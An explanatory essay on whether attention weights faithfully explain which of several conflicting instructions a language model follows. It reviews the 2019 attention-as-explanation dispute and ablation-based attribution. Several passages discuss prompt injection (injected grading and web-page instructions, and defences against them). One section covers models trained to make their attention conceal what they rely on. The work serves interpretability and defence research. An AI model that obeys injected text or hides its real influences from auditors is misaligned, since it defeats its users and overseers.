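# Do attention weights explain which instruction a language model follows?

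## Attention weights and the claim that they explain which instruction wins

A large language model receives its instructions as text, usually from several parties. The company that deploys the model writes a system prompt, which sets the rules for every conversation, and the user types a request. In many products the model also receives web pages, emails or the output of software tools. All of this arrives as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and instructions in different parts of the sequence can conflict.

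Suppose the system prompt contains "answer in English", the user's message contains "answer in French", and the model answers in French. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of instructions to define the problem. People who work with language models often explain such a result by saying that the French instruction received more attention. "Attention" has a technical meaning here. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes numbers called attention weights, and anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can check whether the French instruction received the larger ones.

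Include Security's *Improving LLM Security Against Prompt Injection*, a 2024 guide for software security testers, claims that when instructions conflict, the one that receives more attention is more likely to shape the output. Its evidence is a handful of exchanges with GPT-4 through OpenAI's public interface. That interface returns text but no attention weights, so the guide infers the shift in attention from the same output it uses the shift to explain. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to long prompts. It proposes that a reasoning instruction gets nearly all the attention in a 10-line prompt, but in a 60-line prompt has to share it with more urgent-sounding rules about length and style.

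Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence. They examined a model during a representative failure, just before it produced "Je", and found that attention was concentrated on the user's instruction rather than the system's, especially in the later layers. They conclude that attention accounts for such failures "in part". The size of its contribution depends on what else the model computes between the attention weights and the answer.

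### What one attention head does

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and its form of attention. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Each layer has several attention heads (eight in the original design) that work in parallel and have their own learned matrices. The example here is one head at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces the first token of its answer.

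The head multiplies the vector at that position by a learned matrix to get a query, $q$. It multiplies the vector at every position so far, the current one included, by two other matrices to get a key, $k$, and a value, $v$, for each token. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, a single number that tends to be large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides it by the square root of $d$, the length of those vectors. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

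$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t'} \exp(q \cdot k_{t'} / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$. The head uses these weights to add up the value vectors:

$$o = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

A last matrix converts $o$ to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the vector already there.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that, as a consequence of this arithmetic, queries and keys determine which tokens a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information it takes and how that information affects the output. Attention weights show only which tokens the head takes information from.

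Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a modest gap between two scores becomes a large ratio between the weights. If one token's scaled score exceeds another's by about 0.92, its weight is 2.5 times as large. The ratio between two weights depends only on those two tokens' scores. Adding fifty lines to a prompt lowers the weight on both language instructions, but for given queries and keys it lowers them by the same factor. Dilution of the kind that *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* proposes can therefore weaken an instruction relative to everything else in the residual stream, but within one head it can't put French ahead of English unless the added text also changes the queries or the keys.

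### Weight times value

After its last layer, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. The answer starts in English if the score of an English opening minus the score of a French one is above zero, and in French if it is below zero. Since the heads add their outputs together, researchers can split this difference into the amount each head contributed directly from each source token, a technique called direct logit attribution.

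The table does this for an imaginary head A. The figures are invented, and each instruction counts as a single token for simplicity.

| Source token | Attention weight | Effect on the English-minus-French score per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instruction | 0.2 | +4 | +0.8 |
| French instruction | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Opening token of the prompt | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A in total | 1.0 | | +0.3 |

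Head A gives the French instruction 2.5 times as much attention as the English one, but it still pushes the answer towards English because each unit of attention on the English instruction has four times the effect. The opening token takes nearly a third of the attention and doesn't push the answer towards either language. Real models also have such tokens, called attention sinks, which draw a great deal of attention while carrying little meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) studies them.

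If a head B elsewhere in the model also contributes −1.0, the total is −0.7 and the model answers in French. Someone who had inspected only head A's weights would have correctly predicted French, even though head A's contribution counted against French. The model answered in French because of head B, whose weights nobody had inspected.

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) multiplied attention weights by value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Zeng found that the system and user instructions pushed the predicted token's score in opposite directions in 25.61% of the system-user conflicts.

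*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that attention weights are not identifiable once the text has more tokens than the head has dimensions, meaning that a different set of weights could have produced exactly the same head output. With more value vectors than dimensions, some of the vectors are combinations of others, so weight can move between tokens without changing the sum. Heads often have 64 or 128 dimensions, and most prompts that include a system prompt have more tokens than that. The weights aren't arbitrary, since the head did compute one particular set, but a difference between two attention patterns may not affect the head's output.

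### Many heads, many layers

Two heads make a simple example, but Zeng and colleagues put the number at up to 1,024 for a Llama model of about seven billion parameters. Feed-forward (or MLP) layers sit between the attention layers and transform the vector at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues estimate that they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP layer could amplify what the heads have gathered about the two language instructions, cancel it or combine it into something new, and the attention weights in that layer would be the same in every case.

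After the first layer, attention to a position is no longer attention to its word alone. In the first layer, the vector at the position of the word "French" represents that word and its place in the text. After that, it also holds whatever the heads at that position gathered from earlier tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates this with a three-token calculation in which the final position puts 30.9% of its weight on the first token, 44.0% on the second and 25.1% on itself. Its new vector is a blend of all three, and a head in the next layer that attends to this position receives that blend.

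When the system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French, information can pass only from the system prompt to the user's message, because each position gathers information only from itself and earlier positions. The vectors at the user's words can therefore carry information about the English instruction. An attention head in a late layer that puts half its weight on "French" might be retrieving information that the request contradicts an earlier rule. A head might also put no weight on "English" and still receive the English instruction through a full stop or line break whose vector picked it up several layers earlier.

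Studies differ on how much this mixing undermines a reading of the weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, conclude that it makes raw attention weights unreliable as explanations. They devised two ways of tracing attention back through the layers to the original tokens, and both agreed better than the raw weights did with the effect of removing tokens. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, also included other parts of the attention block, such as the residual connection. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) likewise treats components other than attention as essential to how information mixes. *On Identifiability in Transformers* reaches a milder conclusion, that tokens mix heavily but the original token at a position remains largely recoverable, with less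 certainty in the later layers. On that evidence, an observer can learn something about the word "French" from the weight on its position, but less from heads in deeper layers.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives the clearest case of an attention pattern that both informs and misleads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Its weights are easy to read and often account for the output. But the head can find the right place only because a head in an earlier layer has already passed information about each token one position forward. Someone looking at that earlier head would see it attend to the previous token and would have no reason to think that anything depended on it. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the naive reading of attention is correct for heads that act in isolation but can fail where one head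 feeds another. Their models had at most two layers and no MLP layers, so a full-sized model has many more places where the naive reading could fail.

### Which instruction should win

Developers, rather than anything in this machinery, determine which instruction the model should follow. They do this with an instruction hierarchy, an intended order of authority among the sources of instructions. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) uses the standard order, which ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. Under that order, the answer should have been in English.

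Models vary widely in how well they follow the order of priority. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations and found overall compliance between 32.9% and 97.8%. The average was 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when text returned by a tool contradicted the user. Moon and colleagues tested 13 models and found instead that conflicts between system and user were the hardest. The two groups used different models and tasks, so neither ranking seems to hold generally. In Moon and colleagues' study, GPT-5 kept above 95% of its conflict-free performance in every language, while Qwen3-30B mostly stayed near 20%. In several models an English instruction was the most binding when it had the higher priority, and in most it was also the hardest to override when it had the lower one. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found some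 models in which the hierarchy held, some in which it was reversed and some in which the channel made no difference, so an explanation of why a French instruction won has to be specific to a particular model.

Prompt injection is a hostile form of this conflict, unlike a user's request for French. The injected text reaches a model as data or low-priority input but carries instructions meant to override the legitimate ones. For example, a line on a web page might tell an email assistant to forward its owner's messages. McCauley and colleagues treat injection as a failure of the instruction hierarchy. On that view, the question in both cases is what made the lower-priority text prevail, and an attacker only makes a wrong answer more harmful.

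### Faithfulness, and how to test for it

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the model's output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. "The model gave more attention to the other instruction" sounds very plausible because readers associate the word "attention" with human concentration. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights are faithful explanations.

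Their usual check is ablation, which means removing or disabling a piece of text or a component of the model and measuring the effect on the output. The result depends on what exactly one removes. Return to heads A and B, and delete the French instruction from the prompt. Head A's weight on the remaining tokens rescales to 0.4 for the English instruction and 0.6 for the opening token, so its contribution rises from +0.3 to +1.6. If head B still adds −1.0, the total is +0.6 and the model answers in English. (A real head B might well change too.)

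If we instead leave the text in place and set only head A's value vector for the French instruction to zero, head A contributes +0.8, the total is −0.2, and the answer is still French. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses this narrower kind of ablation, which leaves the queries and keys, and hence the weights, unchanged. Both results are correct, but deletion measures every effect of the text's presence, including the weight it draws away from other tokens, while zeroing the value measures only the effect of what the head copied from it.

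### Four claims

When someone says that attention explains which instruction won, they may be making any of four claims, and the claims need different evidence.

The predictive claim is that attention correlates with which instruction the model follows. Establishing it requires measuring attention and outcomes on conflicts that weren't used to design the measurement, and preferably comparing attention with simpler predictors, such as the instruction's wording or position. The prediction must also be about which instruction wins, rather than whether an injection is present. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) makes this distinction, and finds that attention diverted to injected text is a strong sign of a successful attack. A blatant injection may be easy for the model to both recognise and reject.

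Attribution is the claim that attention shows which text influenced the answer. *AttnTrace* (2025) starts from this claim. It treats the weight on a token as a measure of influence and averages it over heads, layers and the tokens of the response. The natural way to test the claim is ablation. If the claim is true, removing the text with the highest attention should change the answer more than removing other text of similar length.

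Control is the claim that changing attention changes the outcome. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention steering as shifting weight to chosen instruction tokens while the model runs. Evidence for control has to come from such interventions, and they need to be compared with arbitrary changes of the same size, since almost any large disturbance inside a network will alter its output. Zeng added a vector to a model's internal state to try to strengthen the system prompt, and found that a random vector of the same size also changed how long the answers were.

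The remaining claim is that attention weights completely explain which instruction the model follows. For this to be true, the weights would have to determine the outcome regardless of what the value vectors and MLP layers did. That is hard to believe, because the formula for $o$ contains $v_t$ as well as $\alpha_t$.

None of the other three claims establishes this one. Prediction can succeed because of a common cause, since forceful wording might draw attention and also win the conflict by some other route. It can also succeed by luck, as it did for the observer of head A. Attribution can be correct without identifying the mechanism. Deleting the French instruction raised head A's contribution by 1.3, but only 0.5 of that came from removing a push towards French. The other 0.8 came from the English instruction receiving the freed attention weight. An analyst who knew only that the French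 text mattered could not tell which of these effects was at work.

Changing a model's answer by changing an attention weight doesn't show that the weight caused the original answer. Control is still the most tempting of the three claims, because an intervention looks like proof of cause. Suppose we raise head A's weight on the English instruction from 0.2 to 0.4 and shrink its other two weights in proportion, to 0.375 and 0.225. Head A now contributes +1.225, the total becomes +0.225, and the model answers in English. But the original answer was French because of head B, which the intervention outweighed without changing. Even if all three claims held for some model, we would still need to explain the weights, since they come from queries and keys that earlier layers helped to build.

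*Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of language models that grade students' work, found that more attention to a defensive instruction did not reliably mean a weaker attack. The study measured attention before and after an instruction was injected. Attention to the sentences of the marking rubric, initially between 0.005 and 0.015, fell by about 0.001, compared with about 0.0002 elsewhere, and the injected text drew more attention than the rubric. When a defensive instruction was added, it received the most attention, and attention to the rubric recovered to a level above that of the injected text. These measurements fit the claim that attention explains which instruction wins. However, all the defences tested reduced attention to the injected instruction, yet they differed substantially in how well they stopped it. The paper suggests that some defences have less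 opportunity to shape how the model first interprets the injected instruction, however much attention they get afterwards. This would be true of any defence placed after the injected text, because a later token can't alter the vectors of an earlier one.

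## The dispute over attention as explanation since 2019

The dispute over attention weights began with models much smaller and simpler than today's language models. Most of the early experiments used text classifiers, which sorted, for example, film reviews into positive and negative or news stories by topic. In a typical classifier, a recurrent network called a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) read the text word by word in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer assigned each vector a weight and added up the weighted vectors, and an output layer turned the sum into a prediction.

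Each text therefore had one set of attention weights, and only the output layer came after it. This resembled the French and English example with only head A and no later layers. Such a simple network was a promising place to look for attention weights that explain the output. Researchers often highlighted the words with the highest weights to explain a classifier's output.

### Comparing and swapping the weights

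In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a model's prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and a very different set of weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both conditions on seven binary classification tasks, using texts that included film reviews, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge notes. They also tested them on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

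For the first test they used two other measures of importance and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ. The gradient measures how sharply the prediction responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out, a form of ablation, measures how far the prediction moves when a word is deleted. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

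In the BiLSTM models, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. For IMDB film reviews, τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on the order of a little over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace didn't treat either measure as the truth, and they acknowledged that large numbers of irrelevant words could have added noise, though such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out.

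They suspected that the recurrent network was the cause. When the attention layer weights the word "waste", the vector at that position may already contain information from any other word in the review. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processed each word separately, the average τ against gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. So the weights tracked importance fairly well when each vector represented only its own word.

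For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. First they randomly shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights seemed to show that the word "waste" produced the verdict. The search found alternative weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's score was 0.01 with either set. Random shuffling typically changed the score by 0.006. Every dataset contained many texts with such alternatives, which were often almost as different from the original weights as possible.

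The discharge notes that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Changing the weights did change these predictions, probably because they depended on only a few words in each note. A prompt containing a short injected instruction may be more like those notes than like a film review, in which dozens of words support the same prediction.

### Removing the heaviest items first

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, which was whether the weights ranked the attention layer's own inputs in the right order of importance, regardless of how those word vectors had been produced. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and reran the output layer, then continued down the ranking until the predicted class changed. If this took only a few removals, the highest weights were on the inputs that the decision depended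 on.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019) tested models that sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, into five or ten classes. Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two removals often had nearly the same effect. In recurrent models that gave weights to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. Some of this is due to redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

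Serrano and Smith therefore compared attention with other ways of ranking words for removal. Removing words in order of attention often changed a model's decision sooner than removing them in random order, but ranking them by gradients tended to work better. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed context before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the documents. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Some models spread their attention over hundreds of words, and a large fraction of those words often had to be removed before the decision changed. A list that long would explain little, even if attention had ranked the words perfectly.

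Here too the results depended on how much context the vectors included. Decisions changed after fewer removals in models whose vectors drew only on nearby words than in recurrent models, and after the fewest in models whose vectors drew on no other words. In that last group, attention was generally at least as good a guide as gradients. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. This partly supports the attribution claim and suggests that attention is most useful for choosing which text to test first.

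### "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. The search detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and chose new ones separately for each text. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce such weights. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 numbers while preserving only one output score, and it was bound to find alternatives.

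"Attention is not not Explanation" (2019) argued that a second explanation doesn't refute the first, because attention can be one explanation without being the only one. This limited point seems right. Finding different weights that yield the same prediction shows that the original weights weren't necessary, but the model may still have used them to make the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their own experiments on six of the classification tasks. They retrained the model with its attention fixed to weight every word equally, to see whether it needed attention. They also trained an adversary, a complete second model that learned to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Finally, they gave the weights from each model to a much simpler network that processes words one at a time, to see whether the weights were useful outside the model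 that produced them. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal attention | Simple network using the original weights | Simple network using the adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
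| AG News topics | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |
| Newsgroup topics | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | not tested |

On the two topic tasks, equal attention weights worked almost as well as learned ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Part of the original evidence against attention therefore came from tasks where there was no reason to expect the weights to matter.

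The adversary produced a more mixed result. Adversarial models matched the originals' F1 scores on the four remaining tasks with attention that differed by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale that ends at about 0.69. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that very different attention can accompany the same predictions, although their text-by-text search had exaggerated how easily this happens. But on three of the four tasks the adversary's weights were of little use to the simple network, while the original weights helped it more than weights it had learned for itself. The original weights evidently contained real information about which words mattered. (The exception was anaemia, where the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the originals.)

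Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original model from different random starting points. Attention varied considerably between these runs for patients without diabetes, so the extreme alternatives for those patients were less impressive than they had seemed. For the short review sentences, attention stayed surprisingly stable.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "explanation". An explanation that only has to be plausible should be tested by asking people whether they find it convincing, and the existence of alternative explanations doesn't count against it. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that alternatives matter when an explanation has to be faithful, and they advised caution in using attention to find the one true explanation of a model's decision. An analyst who wants to know why an assistant obeyed a web page needs a faithful explanation, so the two papers disagree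 less on this question than their titles suggest. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) later observed that neither side had definitive theoretical support, since both had relied mainly on experiments.

### Low attention to text that matters

Apart from the trained adversary, the models in these studies had learned their attention through ordinary training. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can also train a model to give almost no attention to a chosen set of words while still relying on them.

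One of their classifiers read short biographies and distinguished surgeons from other physicians, using data in which gender was a useful clue. Three graduate students looked at the words highlighted by the attention weights and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention. Both models were about 96% accurate, compared with about 93% for one trained without the gender words, so both were using gender. The students rated the manipulated highlights nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4).

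Information from the hidden words reached the output by other routes. In recurrent models, it moved into the vectors of neighbouring words, where attention could pick it up. Some simpler models gave the hidden words larger vectors, so that even a tiny attention weight had an effect.

Pruthi and colleagues got similar results with BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, after restricting which tokens could exchange information. They could suppress either the average attention across heads or the highest attention in any head, so checking each head separately might not have exposed the problem. They didn't test a model that follows instructions, but the method doesn't seem limited to models with a single attention layer.

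An auditor therefore can't conclude from low attention that a piece of text didn't influence the output, especially when the audited company trained the model. It is safer to delete or change the text and see whether the output changes. A developer could also make attention weights misleading by accident. For example, a company might train an assistant to give little attention to instructions in web pages, then cite the low attention as evidence that the assistant is safe. The training may have moved the influence elsewhere without reducing it.

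### High attention to text that counts against the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish text that supports a prediction from text that counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a check for this problem. Their test takes the token with the highest weight, removes it and measures the model's confidence in its original prediction:

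$$\Delta C = \text{confidence with the token} - \text{confidence without it}$$

If $\Delta C$ is negative, the model is more confident in its prediction without the token. The token was lowering that confidence, so an explanation that credited it for the prediction got the direction of its effect wrong.

If Head A were the whole model, it would fail this test, because it attends most to the French instruction and deleting that instruction strengthens its push towards English.

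Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on six tasks, using models that included LSTMs, convolutional networks and two transformers that answer questions about images. Raw attention was among the worst performers. Methods that multiplied attention by its gradient, which can be negative, did much better. The usual faithfulness tests had missed the problem because they measure how much a token matters but not the direction of its effect.

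This error is especially likely when instructions conflict, because the prompt then contains text that should push the answer in opposite directions. A model might attend strongly to a system rule and then break it, and a list of the most attended text would present the rule as a cause of the violation. The problem is not limited to models with one attention layer. Finding the direction of an effect requires ablation, gradients or the value vectors.

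### A reply to the non-uniqueness argument

*On Identifiability in Transformers* raised the other main objection to using attention as an explanation. It proved that, in long texts, different attention weights can produce the same head output, so the output might have been the same even if the weights had been different.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, reply that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect, because one can remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Let $T$ be a matrix with one row for each token, containing what the head would add to the output per unit of attention on that token. The head's output is then $\alpha T$. Naim and Asher split the weights into two perpendicular parts:

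$$\alpha = \alpha^{\perp} + \alpha^{\sharp}, \qquad \alpha^{\sharp} T = 0, \qquad \sum_t \alpha^{\sharp}_t = 0$$

The second part contributes nothing to the output, so they discard it and call what remains "efficient attention". Its entries still sum to 1 and give the same output as before. Any two sets of weights that produce the same head output also have the same efficient attention, which restores uniqueness.

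They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative and can therefore still be read as shares. A case with three tokens shows that this is false. If the tokens contribute 0, 1 and 2 per unit of attention, and their weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output is 0.03. The pattern (1, −2, 1) adds up to zero and contributes nothing to the output, so the method subtracts as much of it as the weights contain. The result is approximately (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). The output is still 0.03, but the third weight is now negative, so the weights can't be read as shares.

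The uniqueness result holds despite this error, but it establishes less than it may appear to. One can calculate efficient attention from the head's output and $T$ alone, without the original weights. It is necessarily consistent with the output, and it depends on the value vectors as well as on attention. It is unique only for a given head output. In a classifier with a single score, two different attention-layer outputs can produce the same prediction even though their efficient attention differs.

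Naim and Asher tested the method on the type of classifier Wiegreffe and Pinter used, which has one attention layer, and left modern transformers to future work. Replacing the original weights with efficient ones barely changed the predictions, and the efficient versions of the adversarial and original weights were mostly close to each other. The match was worse on the smallest dataset, where the adversarial model had also reproduced the original predictions less closely. These results answer the objection that attention can't be explanatory because it isn't unique. They don't support the claim that attention is a complete explanation, which Naim and Asher say would also involve the residual stream and the MLP layers.

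### From classifiers to language models

Of all these experiments, the search for alternative weights depends most on having a single attention layer. In a BiLSTM classifier, a researcher can change the weights and keep everything else fixed. In a language model, changing the weights in an early layer changes the vectors, queries and keys in every later layer. Changing one head out of hundreds may have no visible effect because the other heads compensate, so an unchanged answer would be weak evidence about attention as a whole.

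The test with equal weights doesn't transfer well to language models either. Attention is the only way for information to move between token positions in a standard transformer, so equalising the weights everywhere would probably leave the model unable to do most tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that a task might not need attention therefore can't apply to the whole model, though it may well apply to a particular head.

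Removing the most attended items is easier to adapt. Serrano and Smith warned that a changed decision is too coarse a signal for language modelling, where almost any edit might alter the next word. Conflicting instructions largely avoid this problem, because an experimenter can check only whether the answer is, for example, in English or French. Removal can also test the averaged attention that *AttnTrace* relies on. Mixed context is still a problem, and is probably worse in a model with many attention layers.

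Recent evidence from language models supports the predictive claim. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with various verbs. For questions in which X was false, it measured how much attention went to X from the last token of the prompt. All ten models gave X more attention on average when they answered incorrectly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine, even after allowing for the length of X. But the study didn't alter the attention, so the extra attention may have caused the errors or merely accompanied them.

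In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) intervened on attention and presented their work as extending the 2019 dispute to models that generate text. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models with about one and three billion parameters, all small by current standards. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer, which raised the attention on those tokens by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens.

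The extra attention made no difference to GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model. It seemed to harm the larger Llama model, and its effects on OPT roughly cancelled out. But inserting commas at clause boundaries made the models' predictions hold up better 40 to 80 tokens later. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what the model computes at their positions rather than how much attention they receive.

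This is evidence against a general rule that more attention means more influence, but it isn't strong evidence about instructions. The Llama results came from only two random seeds, and the researchers didn't confirm that attention had also risen at the longer distances where they found no benefit. They also pushed every head in the same direction. If only a few heads determine which instruction a model follows, an intervention on those heads might succeed where this one failed.

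## Averaged attention checked against removing the text

A model with 1,000 attention heads assigns 1,000 weights to every earlier token each time it generates a new one. Security researchers often average these weights into one number per sentence of the prompt, then treat the sentences with the highest numbers as the ones that influenced the model. Ablation can test this attribution by removing those sentences and checking whether the output changes.

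### What an average shows on its own

The grading study *Important You should give me full credits!* averaged attention over every layer and head of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Attention to the rubric fell by about 0.001 when a student's answer contained an injected instruction, compared with about 0.0002 elsewhere. The study interprets this as the injection drawing the model's focus away from the rubric.

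Very different changes inside the model can produce the same change in the average. With 1,000 heads, the average falls by 0.001 if every head shifts a thousandth of its attention away from the rubric, or if one head shifts all of its attention away and the other 999 don't change. The second case would matter much more to someone looking for the cause of a wrong grade, especially if that head had a large effect on the output.

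The larger drop in attention to the rubric could also be dilution. If the injected text lowered every existing weight by 10%, a rubric sentence that started at 0.010 would lose 0.001, and a sentence that started at 0.002 would lose 0.0002. These are the differences the study found, but in this example the injection has no special effect on the rubric. Inserting a harmless passage of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

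The study also compared three defensive instructions. The first came before the student's answer and told the model to treat the answer as data. It lowered attention to the injected text by 54.5%, while a warning and a final constraint placed after the answer lowered it by about 28% and 32%. The final constraint received the most attention of the three (about 0.090, compared with 0.073 for the first defence and 0.071 for the warning), but it reduced attention to the injected text less than the first defence did. This comparison ranks the defences by attention to the injected text rather than by the resulting grades, so it can't show whether attention to the defence or to the injected text predicts the grade.

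The study measured grades separately from attention. With defensive instructions in place, handwritten injections still raised Qwen3-4B's grades in 23.2% of attempts on average, and long lists of fake graded examples raised them in 84.4%. The attention maps cover only the handwritten injections.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, kept the layers and heads separate and averaged over tokens instead. Their maps show how much the tokens in a tool's response attend to the user's request. This attention was weaker when the response contained an instruction that conflicted with the request than when it contained a compatible instruction or none. They use this promising signal to detect injections. But the model computes this attention between two parts of the prompt before it produces any answer, so the map for a given prompt would be the same whether the model then obeyed the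 injected instruction or ignored it.

Without ablation, an averaged attention map can show that attention shifted when the injected text appeared, but not that the shift changed the answer.

### Using ablation to learn which heads to count

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used ablation to work out how informative each head's attention is about influence. They call their method AT2 (Attribution with Attention). They define a piece of text as influencing an answer if removing it would substantially change the probability of that answer.

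They started from the observation that plain averaging is unreliable. In earlier work by Cohen-Wang and others, averaging had come close to the results of repeated ablation for some models but had been very inaccurate for others. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) also found differences between models. It used the mean attention to supplied text in each layer to detect whether a model was relying on memory rather than on that text, and the AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.846 for a Mistral model and 0.784 for a Llama model.

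One reason averaged attention is unreliable is that heads have different functions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of one kicker's shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and listed all three of his field goals. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the report. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. The plain average counts all these heads equally, and it scored a seemingly arbitrary token highest.

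AT2 gives each head its own coefficient. To score a piece of text $i$, it computes

$$s_i = \sum_h \theta_h \, a_{h,i}$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the total attention weight that head $h$ puts on the tokens of that text, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_h$ sets how much that head counts, and the sum covers every head in every layer. If all the coefficients are equal, the scores rank the text in the same order as plain averaging.

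The coefficients come from a large set of ablations. The researchers took 2,000 training examples, each with a prompt and the model's response. For each one they removed a random selection of context tokens, with each token having a 50% chance of removal, by blocking attention to those tokens in every layer and head. They then measured the probability that the model would still produce a given sentence of its original response. They did this 32 times per example, which required about 64,000 runs of the model in total.

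Training starts with equal coefficients and adjusts them so that the combined score of the text remaining in the prompt correlates as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original sentence (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model produces it to the probability that it doesn't). AT2 can then score a new answer from the attention weights alone, without removing any more text.

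### An example with two heads

Suppose an assistant reads a web page and recommends a phone called the Alpha. The page contains an injected instruction to recommend the Alpha and a copyright notice that mentions the phone's manufacturer. We want to know which passage influenced the answer more. The model has only two attention heads, C and D, and all the figures are invented.

| | Injected line | Copyright notice |
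|---|---|---|
| Attention weight in head C | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Attention weight in head D | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Score with coefficients of 0 for C and 1 for D | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Average attention ranks the copyright notice first. To check this, we remove each passage in turn and then both. The probability that the model recommends the Alpha is 82% with both passages present, 73% with only the injected line, 38% with only the copyright notice and 27% with neither. In log-odds, these are about 1.5, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.0. Removing the injected line therefore lowers the log-odds by 2.0, compared with 0.5 for removing the notice, so average attention ranks the two passages in the wrong order.

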